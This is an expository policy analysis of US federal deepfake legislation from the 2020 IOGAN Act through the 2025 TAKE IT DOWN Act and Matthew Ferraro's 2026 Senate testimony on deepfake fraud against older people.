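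### The IOGAN Act in Congress

The IOGAN Act moved quickly at first. Anthony Gonzalez, an Ohio Republican, introduced it in the House on September 17, 2019, with another Republican and two Democrats, and the House Science Committee approved it eight days later. Nextgov's *Bill to Combat Deepfakes Passes House Committee* reports that Gonzalez compared deepfakes at that meeting to the scene in which Forrest Gump shakes hands with past presidents, an effect that once only big Hollywood studios could afford.

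Ferraro published his national survey of deepfake legislation on the same day, so the bill was too new to be included. He told Nextgov that new deepfake bills seemed to appear almost every month and usually had "strikingly bipartisan" support.

The committee also adopted an amendment from Jennifer Wexton, a Virginia Democrat, that added research on how to help the public judge whether content is authentic. She argued that new technology would not be enough and that Americans had to learn to spot manipulated content themselves. Ferraro said the amendment was in line with other bills in Congress, which also directed agencies to do research and write reports. He called her emphasis on public awareness "well-taken".

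He did not elaborate, but there is a good case for it. Most people who come across a video on their phones will not run it through detection software, so the software cannot help them. Public education also has a risk, because people who learn to doubt what they see may dismiss genuine recordings. Research could help show which lessons make people more accurate rather than just more suspicious.

The House passed its version by voice vote on December 9, 2019, but the version that became law was a Senate bill from Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, and Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it in May 2020 but did not issue its report, *Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act* (2020), until November. The Senate passed the bill on November 18 and the House on December 8, and it reached the president three days later, according to LegiScan's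 *US SB2904*. The measure, whose early progress had made Ferraro's survey out of date, took 15 months to become law.

### What the IOGAN Act requires

The act gives separate duties to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards.

The U.S. Congress' *Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act* (2020) requires the NSF to support competitively awarded research on "manipulated or synthesized content and information authenticity". This research "may include" tools that verify or detect content, technical markers such as watermarks, studies of how people respond to fakes, work on public awareness, and projects coordinated with the research agencies of the Pentagon and the intelligence community. The word "may" weakens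 Wexton's amendment, because the foundation could legally spend all the money on detection software and none on public awareness. The final act also omits research on the ethics of the technology, which the House version in the Congressional Record had mentioned.

The IOGAN Act may have changed little for the NSF. The Congressional Budget Office found that the foundation was already doing the required work through existing grant programs and would have no significant added costs. NIST would need ten more employees, at an average of $175,000 a year each through 2023, to set up a research program. The Senate Commerce Committee reported a total cost of about $6 million through 2025, including the cost of a report to Congress. The act provided no money, so the work depended on later appropriations.

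NIST must support research toward the measurements and standards that developers need to build better tools for examining synthetic media. These standards might help, for example, a newspaper choosing between two detectors that are each advertised as 95 percent accurate. If one company tested its detector on clean studio footage and the other used blurry clips from a messaging app, the newspaper can't compare the two figures, but it could if both companies had used the same test.

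The act does not require NIST to produce that test or impose it on anyone. NIST must seek advice from companies, universities and public bodies on the research it needs. It must also consider whether government and industry could work together over the long term on voluntary standards.

The heads of the two agencies also had to send Congress a joint report by December 23, 2021, on whether it was feasible to work with private companies, including digital media companies, on research to detect synthetic content. The report also had to include any policy recommendations that could improve communication and coordination between companies, the NSF and other federal agencies. Platforms could clearly help with such research because they see new fakes in large numbers before academic researchers do, but the act did not require them to share anything.

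### Whether the act depends on GANs

The IOGAN Act is named for generative adversarial networks (GANs), and its last section defines them in detail. Most image and video generators now work in other ways. Many use diffusion, which starts with random noise and gradually removes it until a picture appears. A law that covered only GANs would have become obsolete within a few years.

Congress said in one of the act's findings that GANs are unlikely to be the only technique capable of making credible deepfakes and that others may follow. The act's main duties therefore extend beyond GANs. The NSF's duty covers manipulated or synthesized content of any origin and mentions GANs only as an example. NIST's research duty and the joint report both cover "other technologies that synthesize or manipulate content".

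Only one operative clause covers GANs alone. It requires NIST to gather outside advice on the measurement research needed to examine them. Read literally, the clause would not require NIST to seek advice on diffusion models, but this hardly matters because NIST can still do so and its research duty covers those models anyway.

The NSF's duty is broader than the other federal measures in that it also covers manipulation done without AI. The foundation could therefore fund research on cheapfakes such as the slowed-down Pelosi video.

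### From reports to regulation

The main federal measures of 2019 and 2020 compare as follows.

| Measure | Who must act | Harms | Media | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2020 defense act, section 5709 | Director of National Intelligence | Foreign use of deepfakes against US interests | Video, images and audio made or altered with machine learning; machine-generated text | One report, with yearly updates until Congress repealed them in 2022; notices about foreign election deepfakes |
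| FY2021 defense act, section 9004 | Secretary of Homeland Security | Threats to national security, fraud, harassment, civil rights violations and other harm, foreign or domestic | Audio, visual and text content | Yearly reports for five years |
| IOGAN Act | NSF and NIST | No list of harms; findings cite national security and society | Manipulated or synthesized content, made by any technique | Research support, work toward standards and one joint report |

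Neither these measures nor the Defense Department study bans deepfakes, punishes anyone for making them or gives victims a remedy. This is an inference from the statutes, and Ferraro did not raise it as a complaint in his article. He accurately described the measures as reports and research, and separately mentioned that five states had already outlawed some deepfakes. CyberScoop made the contrast more directly, reporting that most federal efforts concentrated on research while state laws focused on recourse for victims.

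Ferraro seems to have thought studies were the right place to start. He told Defense One in June that gathering evidence and preparing the bureaucracy were important steps "right now", and that he expected more legislation and perhaps action by federal regulators. In his December article, he wrote that the recommendations Congress had requested "could lay the predicate for federal regulations of such media".

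The enacted texts support that claim unevenly. Only the Defense Department had to consider recommending legislation, and only to protect military families. The joint report under the IOGAN Act concerns coordination on detection, which agencies and companies can improve without new rules. Homeland Security's recommendations come closest to what Ferraro had in mind, because advice on how to warn users about suspect content could form the basis of a labelling rule for platforms. But the Senate committee had removed the one item that would have required the department to say whether it needed new legal powers. The reports seemed more likely to supply facts for a future law than to propose one.

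Ferraro predicted that the next Congress, beginning in January 2021, would continue the work on deepfakes. He thought that growing fears about fake media, conspiracy theories and disinformation "may soon" make manipulated media a field of federal regulation. He pointed to pending bills that would prohibit certain election deepfakes and attach criminal penalties to others. He also pointed to the states, where about ten legislatures were considering bans and New York had just passed a law on digital replicas of performers.

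The state laws were better evidence of a general trend than of what Congress would do. Clarke's bill had by then been in committee for a year and a half.

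## What followed, 2021 to 2026

### The reports and the prize

The clearest public result of the 2019 and 2020 measures is a 99-page report from the Department of Homeland Security, *Impacts of Adversarial Use of Generative AI on Homeland Security*. Edwards (2025), in *DHS Evaluates Tech Used to Create Digital Content Forgeries*, reported its release in January 2025. The report covers the technology behind "digital content forgeries", how foreign governments and other groups could use them as weapons, and how to reduce the risk.

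Edwards does not identify it as one of the yearly reports that section 9004 of the FY2021 defense act required, but it probably is one. "Digital content forgery" is the section's term. The section also requires the Secretary to act through the department's Under Secretary for Science and Technology, according to ETO AGORA's *Department of Homeland Security Reports on Digital Content Forgery Technology*. Law Street Media's *Questioning U.S. Readiness for Deepfake Attacks* states that Dimitri Kusnezov, an under secretary, led the work and that the department's science and technology staff wrote the report.

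The report recommends combining several defenses, including training people to spot deepfakes and software that examines the context of a suspect item. Its bluntest advice is that federal officials "need to define respective roles" for responding to a foreign AI attack in real time. Law Street Media took this to mean that the government had no plan. The sentence might only mean that existing plans were vague, but even that would be awkward, because Congress had asked five years earlier, in section 5709 of the FY2020 act, which intelligence offices led the work on deepfakes and which should.

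The report's case study is a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon, which spread through millions of Twitter accounts on May 22, 2023. The Russian state network RT amplified it, and share prices fell. The Securities and Exchange Commission investigated but took no action, because whoever made the picture had left no clues. The FY2020 act's requirement to notify Congress would probably not have applied, since the picture had no evident political target and nobody had traced its origin.

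The first yearly report was due by January 1, 2022. None from any other year seems to be public, but the department may have written them, because section 9004 requires it to submit the reports to Congress but does not require it to publish them.

The Defense Department's study of service members was due in May 2021, and the two science agencies' joint report under the IOGAN Act was due that December. Neither seems to be public. In April 2023 the Congressional Research Service described the Defense Department's assignment and the agencies' research duties but cited no finished report on either.

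The DNI owed the congressional intelligence committees a report in June 2020 and could have delivered it without any public record. In 2023 the Congressional Research Service still suggested that Congress ask whether the Pentagon, the State Department and the intelligence agencies knew enough about foreign deepfake technology, a question the DNI's report was supposed to help answer. A crude deepfake in March 2022 had already shown Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, apparently telling his soldiers to surrender, and foreign intelligence operatives had used deepfake photos on fake social media accounts to try to recruit sources.

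IARPA, the agency that was to run the $5 million detection prize, linked to C4ISRNET's article about the competition in December 2019. There seems to be no public record of a launch or a winner. Biometric Update's *US defense bill requires comprehensive deepfake weaponization countermeasures initiative* quotes an official estimate that federal agencies had held more than 840 such contests since 2010, with over $280 million on offer. The average was roughly $330,000 per contest, so a $5 million prize would have been unusually large.

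Federal research on detecting deepfakes went ahead. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, asked for $18 million for its Semantic Forensics program in fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. The program's software looks for details that don't make sense together, such as mismatched earrings on a face.

### The wait for regulation

In December 2020 Ferraro had written that manipulated media "may soon" become a field of federal regulation. It took more than four years.

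In August 2021, Ferraro appeared on the Nextgov podcast *When Seeing No Longer Means Believing, What's a Government to Do?* WilmerHale quoted him as saying that deepfakes were "like an accelerant" for disinformation, which he said already made people angrier and more frustrated with one another. He also discussed recent bills, but the published summaries do not include his opinion of them.

Another guest was Karen Howard of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. She said that people most commonly used deepfakes to exploit others, particularly women, by putting their faces into pornographic videos without consent. When Congress later regulated deepfakes, it addressed this harm first.

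In March 2024, federal law still had no rule specifically against making or spreading deepfakes. Brian Bothwell, the expert interviewed in GAO's *Combating Deepfakes* (2024), knew of three bills before Congress but of no federal laws "really specific to deepfakes". He evidently did not count laws that only ordered reports and research.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on April 28, 2025, and President Trump signed it on May 19. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, real or fake, without their consent. It also requires many websites and apps to remove such images on request. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains both parts in detail.

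The Act's term for a sexual deepfake is "digital forgery", which means an intimate picture or video of an identifiable person that somebody has created or altered with AI or other technology. It is much narrower than the similar-sounding "digital content forgery" of the FY2021 act because it excludes text, sound alone and pictures that are not intimate.

To convict someone of publishing a deepfake of an adult, prosecutors must prove that

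- the defendant knowingly published it through an online service;
- the defendant meant to cause harm, or the publication did cause psychological, financial, reputational or other harm;
- the person shown did not consent to publication;
- the person had not voluntarily exposed what it depicts in a public or commercial setting; and
- what it depicts is not a matter of public concern.

The maximum sentence is two years. For a deepfake of a child, the maximum is three years. Prosecutors do not have to prove lack of consent in these cases, but they must show that the defendant meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire. Threatening to publish a deepfake is also a crime, with a maximum of 18 months if it shows an adult and 30 months if it shows a child. The Act's exceptions include good-faith reports to the police and legitimate medical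 or scientific uses.

The removal duty took effect on May 19, 2026, a year after the criminal provisions. Suppose a college student finds a fake nude picture of herself on a photo-sharing site. At noon on Monday she sends the site a signed notice with the picture's location, a good-faith statement that she did not consent, and her contact details. The site must remove the picture as soon as possible, and by noon on Wednesday at the latest. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. If someone has reposted a cropped version, that copy is arguably not identical, and she may have to send a second notice.

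This is more useful to her than anything in Clarke's DEEPFAKES Accountability Act, which would have required the person who made the picture to label it. She doesn't need to know who made the picture or get a court order.

The FTC enforces the removal duty. A site that does not reasonably comply commits an unfair or deceptive practice. The FTC can also enforce the duty against nonprofit organizations, which are usually outside its authority. The law firm Jones Walker gives May 2026 as the start of FTC enforcement.

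Some of the Act's drafting is loose. The criminal provisions distinguish "intimate visual depictions" from "digital forgeries", but the removal provisions mention only intimate visual depictions, so a court could conclude that sites need not remove deepfakes. The Congressional Research Service also set out the opposite reading, which seems better because the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, so the broader term should include it.

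The Act also does not define "publish". Someone who emails a deepfake to one friend may not have published it in the ordinary sense, although one federal court, interpreting a different law, treated direct messages on Twitter as publishing. The Act also does not specify how the removal duty fits with Section 230, the liability shield for online platforms, so a platform facing an FTC case could argue that Section 230 still protects it.

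Since 2022, a federal law has let people sue over the disclosure of their intimate images, but it does not clearly cover fakes. Bills in two successive Congresses, including the DEFIANCE Act, proposed letting victims of sexual deepfakes sue, but whether they could was still unsettled in May 2025.

### The free-speech objection

Critics of the Act focus on the removal duty. They argue that people will use it against lawful pictures and that the person who posted a picture cannot challenge a site's good-faith decision to delete it. The incentives support their concern, because a site that wrongly keeps a picture up may face FTC enforcement, while a site that wrongly removes one in good faith is immune from claims over the removal. A cautious company with 48 hours to decide will probably delete most of what people report, including a news photograph that a politician finds embarrassing and reports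 as an intimate image.

Supporters can point to the highest courts of six states (Illinois, Indiana, Minnesota, Nebraska, Texas and Vermont), which have upheld state laws against publishing intimate images without consent. Most of these courts applied strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, which requires a law to serve a compelling aim and restrict speech as little as possible. Like those state laws, the Act's criminal provisions require a guilty state of mind, cover only identifiable people and, in cases involving adults, exclude matters of public concern.

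That is a good answer for the criminal provisions but not for the removal duty, the main difference between the Act and the state laws. The Congressional Research Service thought courts might look instead to pending cases about state regulation of social media. The objection to the removal duty therefore seems more serious, even if the Act as a whole is much easier to defend than a labelling rule that also applies to political satire.

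### How the Act compares with Ferraro's forecast

*Forged Faces, Real Liability*, an August 2025 alert from Ferraro's new firm, Crowell & Moring, called the Act "the most far-reaching federal legislation on this subject". The alert lists no author, so the assessment may not be Ferraro's.

Ferraro's Senate testimony does list a later Crowell & Moring alert, *Federal and State Regulators Target AI Chatbots and Intimate Imagery* (October 2025), under his name and others', but misprints the year as 2026. The alert called the Act "the first federal law to limit the use of AI" in ways that can harm individuals.

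In 2020, Ferraro wrote that the reports Congress had ordered could lay the groundwork for regulation. He was right that federal regulation would come, though it took longer than the "soon" he had predicted. Congress started with deepfake pornography, an area where he had thought the government was behind. But outrage about victims seems to have moved Congress more than official studies did. The October alert does not mention the reports, and credits the regulation to well-publicized incidents in American schools in 2024 and 2025, in which boys used AI to make sexual images of girls in their classes.

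In March 2026 the White House proposed a national framework for AI legislation. Ferraro, Growley and colleagues (2026) reviewed it in a Crowell & Moring client alert, *White House National AI Policy Framework Calls for Preempting State Laws*. They called the TAKE IT DOWN Act "the most prominent federal AI law". They also noted that the White House had asked Congress for more law enforcement against AI impersonation scams targeting the elderly and for federal protection against unauthorized AI replicas of real people. The NO FAKES Act, a bipartisan bill then before Congress, would probably provide that protection, although the framework did not mention it.

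The framework would also override some state laws, including those that unduly burden the use of AI for something that would be lawful without it. State bans on election deepfakes might be vulnerable, because a misleading video made with ordinary editing is often legal. Jones Walker reports that such bans already face First Amendment trouble. The framework would leave in place general laws that prohibit fraud or protect children and consumers. According to the alert, most state AI laws dealt with those subjects, and the framework was "far from becoming law". In 2020 Ferraro had praised the states as laboratories for deepfake policy, a role the framework would limit.

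### Ferraro's Senate testimony of July 2026

On July 29, 2026, Ferraro testified at a Senate Special Committee on Aging hearing on fraud against older people. The committee's chairman, Rick Scott of Florida, had invited him, according to Crowell & Moring's *The AI Deception Machine* (2026). In *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro* (2026), Ferraro spoke for himself and not for his firm or former employers. From 2023 to 2025 he had been senior counselor for cybersecurity and emerging technology to the Secretary of Homeland Security, while the department was required to report on deepfakes. He did not mention those reports there.

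Ferraro used "broadcast falsity" for fakes that criminals send to everyone, such as an invented doctor who recommends a supplement on social media. Other scams target one person. In early 2024, criminals staged a video call with deepfakes of a British company's chief financial officer and others, and an employee sent the criminals $25.6 million in 15 payments. The earliest case Ferraro knew of in which a scammer impersonated a relative dated from February 2020. A Pennsylvania lawyer heard a voice he took for his son's asking for $9,000 in bail, and he nearly sent the money before his real son telephoned.

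Ferraro gave few figures for deepfake fraud, and most of them came from companies. Resemble AI, a deepfake-detection company, put losses in the first quarter of 2025 above $200 million. The consulting firm Deloitte said generative AI could raise American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. Hiya, a call-security company, estimated from a survey that 26 percent of people in Britain had received a call with a cloned voice within a year, and that 35 percent of those had lost money.

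These numbers need to be read with care. Deloitte's starting figure is close to the $12.5 billion that American consumers reported losing to all types of fraud in 2024, according to the FTC, so it almost certainly includes fraud that did not involve AI. Hiya's survey relies on people recognizing cloned voices, and they would not notice a good clone. The FTC does not keep a separate count of investment scams that use deepfakes. Section 9004 had required Homeland Security to study deepfake fraud every year, but a witness in 2026 still had to rely largely on estimates from businesses, some of which sell protection against it.

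Ferraro left it to Congress to design specific measures and offered three general recommendations.

Ferraro wanted older people to learn about deepfakes from sources they already trust, such as senior centers, doctors, pharmacists and places of worship. He cited classes in the Chicago area and Maryland, and Finland's teaching of media literacy to young and old. He had taken the same view in 2019, when he welcomed Jennifer Wexton's amendment on public awareness.

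He suggested looking for distorted hands and blurry backgrounds, but the Congressional Research Service had warned in 2023 that people would soon find it very difficult or impossible to spot deepfakes unaided. His suggestion that families agree on a secret word will last longer, because it works however good the fake is.

Ferraro thought that closer coordination between federal and state agencies would help officials, the police and companies share what they know. He and Preston Golson had asked for something similar for companies in 2020.

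Ferraro supported wider use of detection tools and provenance technology. Clarke's 2023 bill would have required provenance data for deepfakes, but Ferraro did not ask for a mandate.

While discussing coordination, he said that "there is no national law on this topic". He meant that no federal statute deals specifically with deepfake fraud. The hearing was about fraud, and a footnote in his testimony excludes intimate images, so the remark doesn't contradict his alerts, which describe the TAKE IT DOWN Act as a federal law on deepfakes. Some states do have a law on deepfake fraud. Under a Pennsylvania law of July 2025, for example, using a deepfake to defraud someone can bring up to seven years in prison, according to *Forged Faces, Real Liability*.

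Federal agencies apply older laws to deepfakes, and Ferraro summed up the principle as "if it is illegal without AI, it is illegal with AI". A thief who clones a voice to steal money commits fraud, just as a human mimic would. On this view, a new federal crime of deepfake fraud would add little. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service in 2023 also thought existing law was enough to deal with malicious deepfakes.

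Since April 2024 an FTC rule has prohibited impersonating a business or a government agency, such as the tax office, but it does not cover a caller who clones the voice of the victim's daughter. The FTC proposed in February 2024 to extend the rule to individuals, and Ferraro was still describing that as a proposal more than two years later. The call would be fraud anyway, but someone would have to find the caller, and Ferraro noted that romance scams, at least, often come from rings based overseas.
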